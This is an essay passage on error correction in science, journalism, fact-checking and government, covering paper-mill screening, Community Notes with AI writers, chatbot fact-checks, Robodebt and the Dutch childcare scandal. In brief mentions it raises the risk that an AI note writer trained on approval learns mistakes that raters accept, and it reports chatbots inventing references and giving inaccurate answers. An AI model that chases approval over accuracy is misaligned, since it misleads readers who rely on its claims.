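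Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, looked for papers from paper mills, businesses that fabricate manuscripts and sell them to researchers who need publications. Mills reuse templates, so their papers tend to resemble one another. The researchers trained BERT, a language model much smaller than those behind chatbots, on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as suspected paper-mill products and an equal number of papers they presumed genuine. They ran it on 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024, and it flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.9 per cent.

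That is about four times the number of retractions that Retraction Watch had recorded across all fields by June 2025. At one working day per flag, an editor would need nearly 1,200 years to look into the whole list.

Many of those days would be spent on genuine papers. In tests on papers whose origin the researchers thought they knew, the model caught 87 per cent of the paper-mill products. It wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the genuine papers in one test and 1 per cent in another. Scancar and colleagues estimate that, if a tenth of all cancer papers come from mills, about 30 per cent of the flags are false alarms, which would be some 78,000 papers. The estimate uses the worse of the two test results. With the better one, the share would be about 8 per cent.

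An editor can learn little from either test about how well the model judges an ordinary paper from a Chinese hospital. The genuine papers came from elite journals or from places with few known paper-mill retractions, and only 5 per cent of those used to develop the model came from institutions in mainland China. Yet the model flagged 36 per cent of all Chinese cancer papers. Most of the paper-mill products it missed were Chinese, which Scancar and colleagues find reassuring because it suggests that the model isn't simply reacting to a Chinese style of English. But the tests included so few ordinary Chinese papers that they would hardly have revealed a bias against them.

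These flags also take much longer to confirm than a counterexample to a theorem. A flag from BERT means only that a paper's title and abstract resemble those of retracted papers, and nobody can say which features triggered it. To confirm the flag, an editor has to ask for the original data, examine the images and perhaps verify the cell lines. Scancar and colleagues insist that a flag justifies a closer look but does not prove fraud.

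Making errors easier to flag can reduce the number that get corrected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a journal can investigate 50 complaints a year and that 80 per cent of the complaints it receives from readers are right. It corrects 40 papers a year. If automated tools then add so many flags that only half of all complaints are right, an editor who takes them in order of arrival will correct 25. Sorting complaints by seriousness and ease of confirmation would help, but it would also take staff time.

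Publishers can get around the queue by treating many papers as one case. After buying the publisher Hindawi, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill papers and closed 19 journals over two years. A publisher that retracted every paper on the BERT list this way could withdraw tens of thousands of genuine ones. Oransky and Marcus also suspect that publishers like mass retractions because they can present themselves as victims of clever criminals, while more consequential fraud by individual scientists gets less attention.

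The model may be more useful before publication. Three journals use it to screen cancer manuscripts as they arrive, and staff investigate further before rejecting any. The journals don't tell authors about a flag, because paper mills would use that information to change their templates. This is sensible, but an honest author whose paper is flagged can't respond to the suspicion unless the editors raise a specific concern.

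### When the error is obvious

If journals were slow to fix errors only because confirming them takes time, they would quickly fix the ones that anybody can confirm. A reference to a nonexistent paper is one of the easiest errors to confirm, and LLMs are known for inventing such references. An audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers found that about one in 277 of those published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a nonexistent paper, a rate that had risen twelvefold in two years (Price, 2026, *One in 277 PubMed-Indexed Papers In 2026 Shows Fabricated References, Says Analysis*).

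One such reference credited a co-founder of Retraction Watch with a *Nature* article that he never wrote. It appeared in November 2025 in a Springer Nature journal, so the publisher of *Nature* could have checked its own catalogue for the article. Retraction Watch's *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references* notes that the journal still hadn't updated the paper a year later. The same page lists a case in which Elsevier was still investigating a year after plagiarism allegations and an author's request for a retraction. A faster checker would not have shortened either delay.

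OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. OpenAI had produced and posted the manuscripts itself, so it didn't need a journal's consent. No researcher's career depended on the three papers, and after one day hardly anyone could have built on them. A wrong sign is also easy to verify once someone points to it. Correction can be this fast when the organization that made the error can also fix it and loses little by doing so. The withdrawals don't indicate how many errors remain in the other 719 manuscripts, and a company with a product to promote might be slower to withdraw a famous result than three obscure ones.

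### A public record of errors

Castillo-Ramirez used AI to find real mistakes in five mathematics papers but wasn't sure what to do with them. Journals rarely publish corrections, and experts often know about errors that nobody has written down. He suggests linking each paper to a public record of which mistakes people have reported, whether anyone has confirmed them and whether the authors have fixed them.

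PubPeer already lets people attach comments to papers. The proposed record would add the status of each report, so a reader could tell an unchecked suspicion from an established error. It would also show when the report arrived, a date that journals now tend not to publish. A mathematician could use it to warn colleagues about a false lemma without first persuading an editor to print a notice.

Two projects that use LLMs to look for errors in papers have handled unconfirmed flags differently. The Black Spatula Project is named after a 2024 paper on flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils, whose authors multiplied 60 by 7,000 and got 42,000 instead of 420,000. The mistake made people's exposure look close to a safety limit when it was less than a tenth of that limit. Elizabeth Gibney reported in *Nature* in March 2025 that the project's volunteers had analysed about 500 papers and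 were contacting the authors before making anything public. YesNoError had checked more than 37,000 papers in two months and posted flags on its website, including many that no person had verified. Nick Brown, co-inventor of the GRIM test, looked at 40 of the papers it had flagged and found false alarms in 14.

A false alarm in a private message takes the author a few minutes to handle. On a public page, it may appear whenever an employer searches for the author's name, and the author has to answer it even if it makes no sense. A public record would therefore work better if it showed a machine's flag only after a named person had reproduced the error, with the author's reply beside it. Confirming errors would again take people's time, but everyone who reads the paper could share the work, and it takes only one reader to confirm a counterexample or a missing reference.

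People would also have to look at the record. In May 2026, Retraction Watch reported on a study that found that warnings on published papers don't change how often other researchers cite those papers. Authors often copy references from earlier papers without checking the originals, so they may never see a warning on the paper's own page. Software that checks a manuscript's references against the record before submission would be more likely to alert them.

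### Newspapers

A newspaper can fix a mistake within an hour of learning about it, because it owns the text, employs the editor who decides, and doesn't have to wait for a university to investigate. Yet newspapers have historically corrected very few of their errors. For *Setting the Record Straight* (2007), the journalism researcher Scott Maier asked news sources to check the accuracy of stories they had contributed to in ten American daily newspapers. They found factual errors in 1,220 stories, and the newspapers had corrected about 2 per cent of those stories.

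Sources can be wrong too, and some of the errors were probably too small to deserve a printed correction. The figure also combines errors that editors knew about and left alone with errors that nobody reported, so it doesn't measure how often editors correct the errors reported to them. If most went unreported, which seems likely, newspapers have more to gain than journals from better detection, since a misspelt name or a wrong date is quick to confirm and causes little embarrassment.

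AI has also added new kinds of error. Tobitt (2026) keeps a list of cases in *AI in journalism*, for the trade publication *Press Gazette*. *The New York Times* presented an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. The *Mississippi Free Press* published an AI-written column by an author who didn't exist, and its editors suspected nothing until they received an invoice in a different name. *Wired* caught a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard the same way in 2025.

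The outlets have mostly responded by taking articles down, and they vary in how much they explain. The Australian site Crikey removed a series of articles and explained that the writer had broken its rules by using ChatGPT while editing them. *The Guardian* said only that it had removed an article from its website "for editorial reasons", so readers who had believed the article would not learn from the notice whether anything in it was false. Crikey and *The Sydney Morning Herald*, which withdrew an academic's article after she admitted using AI to write it, were enforcing rules about how people write. Such rules may protect readers' trust, but removing an article for breaking them doesn't establish that it contained an error.

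A list of known cases can't show how common these errors are, because an invented author who sends a matching invoice may never be discovered. But newsrooms can use the list to decide what to check. A program that compares every quotation with a recording or transcript would have caught the Poilievre quotation before publication. Checking the copy won't reveal that a plausible column about the gig economy has no human author, but a video call with the supposed author might.

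The numbers are also more favourable for checking copy than for checking journals. Suppose a newsroom publishes 100 stories a day, each with 20 checkable facts, and 1 per cent of those facts are wrong. A program that finds 70 per cent of the errors and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the correct facts will raise about 54 flags, 14 of them right. At three minutes each, an editor could check them all in less than three hours. A large newspaper could spare that time, though perhaps not a local one with two editors. This assumes that most facts take three minutes to check, but a claim from a confidential source might take all afternoon.

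A newspaper could test such a program by running it on a random half of its stories, sending all the stories to the people quoted in them, as Maier did, and comparing how many errors those people report in each half. The number of corrections the newspaper prints wouldn't be a reliable measure, because a fall might only mean that fewer readers were complaining.

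## Checking public claims with AI

Fact-checking organisations find and judge other people's errors, and then have to persuade the people responsible to correct them. A fact-checker who finds a mistake in a newspaper story, for example, can tell the newspaper about it, but only the newspaper can correct the story.

Fact-checking still counts as self-correction if one treats public debate as a single system, just as the state includes both a benefits office and the court that overrules it. Newspapers, politicians and charities copy claims from one another, so an error may remain in a dozen places after its source has withdrawn it, and a fact-checker is more likely than any of them to look for all the copies. But nobody can issue a correction for the whole debate, so each organisation that repeated the claim has to correct its own copy, and each reader who believed it has to reconsider.

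### Following one claim

In fully automated fact-checking, software finds claims worth checking, compares them with claims already checked, retrieves evidence and gives a verdict. The British charity Full Fact has mainly automated the first two steps, according to its *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025). Its tools helped find and trace the claim that the UK has the 12th largest "female health gap" in the world.

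Full Fact collects text from newspapers, broadcasts, podcasts, social media and the official record of Parliament, about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. A version of BERT, the kind of small language model that Scancar and colleagues used to screen cancer papers, sorts the claims by type. It discards predictions, for example, because nobody can verify them yet. Other models identify the topic and the speaker and estimate whether a claim is worth a fact-checker's time. Such software can easily recognise a world ranking as checkable, and the tools flagged this one to Full Fact after a wellness company called Manual published it. Software is more likely to miss a claim that is only implied, for example by a photograph, and it may also flag a joke that nobody believes.

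Next, the software looks for repeats. It converts each sentence into a list of numbers called a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. Full Fact found that this method often confused different people or places. It could mistake "Ireland has the 12th largest female health gap" for a repeat of the British claim. Full Fact added a program that recognises names and trained another model to predict matches. More recently it introduced a generative model, which needs far fewer examples to learn from.

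Even a low error rate can still produce many false matches. If the software compares 30,000 claims a day with 500 earlier fact-checks, it makes 15 million comparisons. An error rate of one in 100,000 could then produce 150 false alarms a day.

According to Full Fact's *Does the UK really have the 12th largest ‘female health gap’ in the world?*, *The Guardian*, *The Lancet*, the Scottish government and the libraries of both houses of Parliament were among those that had repeated claims based on data from one company, Manual. A program that searched for evidence and counted reputable sources would have treated these as independent confirmation. To check the claim, someone had to trace it to its origin and judge the research.

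A search for "gender health gap UK" produced the mistaken claim at the top of Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary that appears above search results. Full Fact wrote in February 2025 that it never asks a model whether a claim is true, because it thinks no model can answer reliably. Models have improved a great deal since, but even a much better model can go wrong when respected institutions all repeat the same mistake. At Full Fact, a person does the research, offers the people who made the claim a right of reply where appropriate, and writes the article.

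Full Fact then contacted the organisations that had repeated the claim. The Commons and Lords libraries deleted it from their briefings and added a note that the research didn't meet their standards. The Welsh Parliament deleted its article on the subject, and *The Guardian*, *The Lancet* and the Scottish government amended theirs. None of them had done the research, so admitting the mistake was probably easier for them than retracting a paper is for a scientist.

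In 2025, Full Fact published more than 643 fact-checks, and politicians, broadcasters, newspapers and others corrected or clarified 74 claims, 23 per cent more than the year before. These figures aren't a fair measure of how often fact-checks lead to corrections, since many false claims come from anonymous accounts that will never issue one. They also don't show how many of the 74 corrections began with AI flagging a claim. AI is also adding to fact-checkers' work. Full Fact suspected AI involvement in four of the claims it checked in November 2024, and in at least 27 in October 2025.

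### How Community Notes decides what to show

In the Community Notes programme on the social network X, formerly Twitter, volunteer users write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows a note to everyone only if it scores well enough.

In an early version, a note needed 84 per cent of its ratings to be "helpful", and an organised group could exploit this by voting together. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described a replacement that takes into account who agrees with whom. It predicts each rating as a sum:

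predicted rating = general mean + rater's term + note's term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The general mean reflects how readily people call notes helpful, and the rater's term reflects how generous one person is compared with everyone else. The product of the two viewpoints is positive when a rater and a note lean the same way and negative when they lean in opposite directions. The note's own term is the helpfulness that the other three terms don't account for. The program has no information about who is left-wing or right-wing. It finds the values that best reproduce past ratings, and the resulting viewpoints correspond closely to political leanings.

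Suppose that "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, the overall mean is 0.3, and all raters are equally generous. Suppose also that left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. If the note's own term is *h* and its viewpoint is *v*, the model predicts a rating of 0.3 + *h* − *v* from the left and 0.3 + *h* + *v* from the right.

| | Rating from the left | Rating from the right | Note's viewpoint (*v*) | Note's own term (*h*) |
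|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Note B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

X shows a note only if the note's own term reaches 0.40, so it would show note A but not note B. If nine right-leaning raters and one left-leaning rater judged note B, 90 per cent of its ratings would be "helpful", enough to pass under the old rule. But its own term would be no higher than 0.2, because the model would attribute the support to a shared viewpoint.

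X also makes it harder for notes with few ratings to pass. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) calculates that every note in effect starts with about nine extra ratings that pull its own term towards zero. With *k* real ratings, note A's score is therefore 0.7 × *k*/(*k* + 9). After ten ratings the score is 0.37, so the note stays hidden even though everyone who has read it found it helpful. The score reaches 0.40 with the twelfth rating.

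X's rating rules prevent a handful of friends from getting a note published, but many good notes never collect enough ratings. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that met every condition in X's main model except the score. About a third would have passed if they had kept receiving ratings similar to their existing ones. Of those old enough to follow for 180 days, 44 per cent received no more ratings from eligible raters after their first day.

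X shows only 9 per cent of notes, and they appear on average 26 hours after the post. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after X attached a note. But Laprevotte cites research finding that about 80 per cent of a post's engagement has already happened by the time a note appears. If reposts follow the same pattern, a 46 per cent cut in the remaining fifth would reduce total reposts by only about 9 per cent.

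Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence from its raters is stronger than the evidence for at least five notes that X has already published. In a replay of past data, adding this rule to X's own would have led to 39 per cent more notes being published. Users X had sampled at random liked the extra notes about as much as those that only X's rule had published. The change would make it harder for one established account to suppress a note, but easier for a group to promote one. Five such accounts could get 17.7 per cent of the notes they targeted published, compared with 4 per cent now.

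Requiring agreement across the political divide can also hide a true note that one side dislikes, or show a false one that appeals to both. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, which found that 97 per cent were entirely accurate. That result may not hold for other subjects, because writers can easily find authoritative sources on vaccines.

### Notes written by AI

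X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. Anyone can build one, but it must pass automated quality checks on 50 trial notes before raters see its work. X then limits how many notes it can submit based on how often raters approve of them. People's ratings still determine which notes appear, under the same formula as for human-written notes.

Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, also built the most productive AI writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41 per cent of the proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that X showed, while using only 22 per cent of all ratings. It does this partly by predicting which posts will end up with a note and concentrating on those. It also deletes its own notes if their first ratings are poor, sometimes after only three. This saves ratings, which are the programme's scarcest resource. Many notes stay hidden because they receive too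 few.

The AI learns from notes that people found helpful, so it gets better at writing notes that people approve of. Miller and colleagues measured approval, speed and views but did not check whether the notes were accurate. If raters on both sides tend to accept a certain kind of mistake, the AI could learn to make it more often.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026), working outside the company, compared 1,614 notes their AI wrote on X between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

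| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| X showed the note | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Raters' verdict was "not helpful" | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Average score among people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

X showed fewer of the AI notes than the human notes, but the AI notes usually arrived later because AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post. When Li and Bakker compared ratings from the same people, the AI notes did slightly better. Raters gave the AI note and the human note the same rating in 71 per cent of comparisons, preferred the AI note in 16 per cent and the human note in 13 per cent. The AI's advantage was largest among politically moderate raters and smaller on the right than on the left.

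Raters who criticised a note were more likely to call it unnecessary if an AI had written it, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. They called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often.

R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) seems to contradict Li and Bakker. It found that X showed 18 per cent of AI notes between September 2025 and March 2026, more than double the rate for human notes. But R Street compared all notes, whereas Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts. People can write notes on any post, including ones that hardly anyone will see or rate, while AI writers work from lists of posts that users have asked to have checked. Much of the AI writers' advantage in R Street's figures may therefore come from which posts they write about.

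AI writers have also become faster. By June 2026, X was giving successful AI writers a much larger list of posts, some less than ten minutes old. When X's AI and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, X's AI was first 60 per cent of the time.

Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, and report that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86 per cent in about a year. But the number of human notes shown may have fallen. *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, an online tracker, put AI's share of helpful notes at 53.6 per cent in mid-May 2026. If the share was the same in September, X was showing about 14 per cent fewer notes by other writers than before AI started writing them. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote half of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May. Keith Coleman,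 a vice-president of product at X, replied that people clearly value these notes.

A proposed note can do harm even if raters never approve it. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft that wrongly dated an MSNBC video of a Boston protest to 2017. Only certain users could see the draft on X, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post that has since disappeared. Deleting a draft doesn't correct the copies people have already shared elsewhere.

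### Do AI fact-checks change minds?

A correct fact-check does little for public debate if nobody believes it. Wojcik and colleagues showed human-written notes to randomly chosen survey respondents, and the notes their formula had selected made people less likely to agree with misleading claims. Results for AI have been more mixed.

In 2024, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues published an experiment in which more than 2,000 Americans judged 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline. ChatGPT labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false, but it also labelled four of the true ones as false and gave no definite verdict on most of the other true ones. On average, its assessments didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact-checks did. People became less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had labelled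 as false, and more likely to believe false ones on which it gave no definite verdict.

In this test, ChatGPT flagged 90 per cent of the false claims (its recall), and 82 per cent of the claims it flagged were false (its precision). In a news feed where one headline in ten is false, it would correctly flag nine headlines in every 100 and wrongly flag 18. The model is old, but a newer one with high recall could do the same damage if it also flagged too many true headlines.

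Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more success with conversations the same year. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds of messages. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and found one misleading and none false.

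The two experiments used different tasks and different models, so they can't show exactly why conversation worked better. It probably helped that the AI answered each person's own reasons instead of judging a headline. Participants had also agreed to join a study, but a committed believer at home might never start such a conversation.

A persuasive AI can also mislead people. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 AI models. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Trials of AI fact-checking therefore need to check whether the AI's claims were accurate as well as whether people changed their minds.

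### Asking a chatbot

Many people now ask a chatbot instead of consulting fact-checkers or notes. X users can ask Grok, the site's own chatbot, "is this true?" under any post and usually get an answer within seconds. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language requests to Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. In a test on 188 posts, Grok-3's verdict agreed with a professional fact-checker's 57.9 per cent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time.

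This doesn't establish that Grok-3 was as accurate as a professional. The fact-checkers' low agreement suggests that many of the posts were hard to judge, and a score based on agreement can't show who was right about them. Grok has also made plain mistakes. According to Full Fact, in November 2025 Grok and Google's image search tool wrongly identified fake pictures as showing a real attack on a train at Huntingdon.

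Grok covers posts that Community Notes doesn't. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 69,157 posts that people had asked Grok about and found that only 7,745, or 11 per cent, overlapped with Community Notes activity. But Grok's answers often reach few people besides the person who asked, and volunteers don't rate them before they appear.

Chatbots may also draw volunteers away. Indicator reports on a study that found that requests for notes, notes written, ratings and active contributors all fell in the three months after Grok's launch. Other researchers also saw proposed notes fall but had no proof that Grok caused it. If it did, X's users got quicker answers but lost some of the people who decide which notes everyone sees.

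Tests of chatbots on news have found many errors. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the largest test in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. The most common weakness was sourcing, and 31 per cent of answers had serious problems with it, such as citing an article that didn't support the claim. One answer in five had major problems with accuracy, including outdated facts. The answers date from mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to how often today's models fail.

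Full Fact tested chatbots on false claims about wars and AI-generated images, and OpenAI and Google objected to its method. OpenAI said the developer interface doesn't reproduce what ordinary ChatGPT users see. Google said Full Fact had used outdated versions of Gemini, and that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims. These objections are fair, and testers can meet them by using the public websites and recording the date and version of every answer.

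Errors in chatbots' answers are also hard for anyone else to find. If a newspaper prints the wrong date for an election, thousands of readers see it, and some of them will know the correct date. When a chatbot gives the wrong date, only the person who asked sees it, and they asked because they didn't know the date. They are unlikely to notice the error before election day, and a correction afterwards comes too late for them to vote.

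### Losing the fact-checkers

In January 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and introduce its own community notes. It still removes some dangerous misinformation and, according to Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, uses trusted third parties to help identify it. Laprevotte reports that Meta has published only 6 per cent of the notes users proposed.

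Meta asked its Oversight Board, a partly independent body that reviews its policies, about expanding Community Notes abroad. The board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* concluded that the notes could improve debate if they were fast, widespread and hard to manipulate. It warned against introducing them where they could be dangerous, including in countries with repressive governments or armed conflict.

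Fact-checkers are losing money and readers elsewhere too. Ana Brakus, of the Croatian organisation Faktograf, said in a discussion reported by Poynter that fact-checkers in small countries have relied on project grants, which are now becoming scarce. Google used to label fact-checks in its search results, and people saw those labels more than four billion times in 2019. In June 2025, Google announced that it would phase them out. Fewer organisations may also be using Full Fact's tools. In February 2025, Full Fact reported more than 40 organisations using them in 30 countries, but in its review of the whole year it counted 29 in 14 countries. It may have counted them differently.

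Notes on X depend partly on fact-checkers' work. According to Miller and colleagues' summary, *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found that notes were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers when a post repeated a misleading claim that someone had already documented. AI notes may depend on professionals even more. In Li and Bakker's study, 3.9 per cent of AI notes and 0.7 per cent of human notes cited the fact-checking site Snopes, while 7.7 per cent of AI notes and 1.6 per cent of human notes cited the news agency Reuters.

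The EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checkers, wants Meta to keep professionals alongside community notes. Its members have a financial interest in this. Professionals are also slow. During the 2022 American midterms, the typical fact-check appeared four days after a false story began to spread, according to research that Laprevotte cites. AI notes and chatbots can respond much sooner, especially when someone has already checked the claim. But when a claim is new, somebody still has to call a study's author, ask for unpublished figures or find out where a statistic came from. If fact-checking organisations close, the software that looks for repeated claims will have fewer recent checks to compare them with.

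## Automated decisions that people could not contest

When a benefits office enters a wrong figure in someone's file, the person who loses money is the only one likely to notice. Bureaucracies therefore find many of their errors through appeals and complaints, which work only if people can use them.

Contestability is the practical ability of a person affected by a decision to challenge it and have it changed. A formal right of appeal doesn't guarantee it. People have to learn that a decision has been made about them, understand the reasons well enough to see what is wrong, and get the evidence. They also need time and money to argue their case, and someone who can reverse the decision has to listen.

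An appeal can help an office correct other cases as well as the one appealed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office makes 2,000 wrong decisions in a year, half of them because of a single faulty formula. Of the people affected, 100 appeal to a tribunal and 80 win. If the office corrects only those 80 cases, 1,920 errors remain. If it notices that about 40 of the 80 involve the same formula, it can fix the formula and reopen every case that used it, bringing the number of corrected decisions to about 1,040.

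The number of appeals is a poor measure of the number of errors, because an office that makes appealing harder will receive fewer appeals and may look more accurate.

In Australia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, people spent years contesting decisions based on a computer system's output, while the institutions responsible kept making the same mistake. The Australian and British systems were ordinary rule-based software and the Dutch one was an early predictive model, so none of the three cases involved an LLM.

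### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services looked for overpayments by taking a person's income from tax records, dividing it evenly among the fortnights it covered, and comparing the result with what the person had reported. The scheme became known as Robodebt.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but not for a casual worker. Suppose a waiter earns $1,300 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. Then the shifts stop, and the waiter claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. Under simplified rules, the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. The tax office's records show earnings of $16,900 for the year, an average of $650 a fortnight.

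| Fortnights on benefits | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $650 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $225 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $3,575 |

The waiter reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the averaged figures produce a debt of $3,575.

Before Robodebt, staff usually looked into such a mismatch themselves, for example by asking an employer for pay records. Under the new scheme, the department asked recipients to explain the mismatch, and treated the debt as real if they didn't reply or their explanation wasn't good enough. People had to find payslips from years earlier, sometimes from businesses that had closed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that disadvantage,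 disability or distress kept some people from replying. The department passed some debts to private collectors and also took money directly from benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

The Australian government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the final settlement. The government collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them.

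The software correctly did the arithmetic that officials had specified. The error was treating an average as proof of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the law required officials to use actual fortnightly income. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 passed on the department's advice that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was required and didn't mention averaging. The Royal Commission into the scheme later found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the advice had changed.

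Recipients who appealed often won. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Bill Shorten, a later minister for government services, said that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had questioned the legal basis for averaging in a series of decisions from 2016. Shorten was attacking his political opponents, but the judgment also refers to many such decisions. The department accepted the result for the person who had appealed but kept averaging everyone else's income.

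The department could disregard rulings against it in other cases because it didn't appeal them. Rulings by the tribunal's first tier stayed private and settled only the case at hand, and the Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". As The Canberra Times's *Like reading your own obituary* explains, an appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public. A further appeal could have taken the legal question to the Federal Court, and the department would have had to follow the court's answer in every case.

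The same thing nearly happened in the Federal Court. When a nurse named Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left the court no reason to rule. Deanna Amato brought a second case, in which the government conceded in November 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. It abandoned the practice the same month.

Recipients detected the error, reported it, and persuaded a tribunal that they were right. The tribunal corrected their individual cases, but the department did not remove the cause of the error, which is the last step of self-correction. For the many people who never appealed, the process stopped earlier, at the reporting step.

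Other checks failed too. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the parts played by lawyers, the tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner. Beach notes the Commission's finding that officials had obtained a report from the Ombudsman by deception. The Commission also found that Alan Tudge, the human services minister from 2016, had used recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism, which gave others a reason not to complain. It considered that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, almost three years before the scheme ended.

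Repair has taken even longer. The government agreed in 2020 to refund what it had collected, and a settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million. The Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and these supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. The government settled that claim too, for A$475 million in compensation, so no court has ruled on it. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share the money. The last payments are projected for July 2028. The scheme, which was supposed to help save A$1.7 billion over five years, has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

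### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. From 2013, it used a model trained on past applications to estimate how likely each new one was to contain an error, and sent those with the highest scores to an official for review. For several years, the model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official received no explanation of why an application had scored highly, so neither the official nor the parent could tell what was suspected to be wrong with it.

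The model selected people to investigate, but what they owed depended on how the tax authority read the law. If parents could not show that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority treated them as ineligible for any benefit that year.

Suppose a family has childcare costs of €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000. They can prove that they paid €1,500 of their €2,000 share. If the authority reduced the benefit in proportion to the missing €500 of the €12,000, they would repay about €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would have to repay all €10,000.

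For years, parents who appealed lost because the highest court for such cases, the administrative division of the Council of State, accepted the authority's reading of the law, and lower courts largely followed the division. In October 2019 the division reversed its position and held that the authority could set the benefit in proportion to the costs parents had actually paid. Two years later, in a review of its own work, it acknowledged that it had kept to the harsh reading for too long.

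The chain therefore failed at judgement. Parents had noticed that the demands were out of all proportion and had told a body with the power to act. But the judges mostly asked whether the authority had applied the rule, and it had. The parents needed somebody to question the rule itself, which Argyris and Schön would call double-loop learning. Some parents also faced a more basic obstacle, because the authority either didn't tell them which documents were missing or gave the courts incomplete files.

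Removing the model would not have prevented the scandal. In one of its best-known episodes, fraud investigators suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of more than 200 families who used it. The National Ombudsman criticised this in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo saying that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the families. Her superiors set the memo aside, and parliament did not see it until 2020. A parliamentary committee's report that December, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned a month later.

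The model probably made matters worse for foreign residents and for poorer families, who receive larger benefits and so had more to repay. It may also have reinforced earlier mistakes. If officials had wrongly rejected an application because of one missing receipt, and the model was then trained on that application as an example of an incorrect one, it would learn to flag similar families.

### Horizon

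British subpostmasters run local post offices as small businesses. From around 1999 they had to do their accounts on Horizon, a computer system built by Fujitsu. Bugs in Horizon sometimes made it look as though money was missing from a branch. The Post Office held subpostmasters responsible for these shortfalls and brought private prosecutions against many of them.

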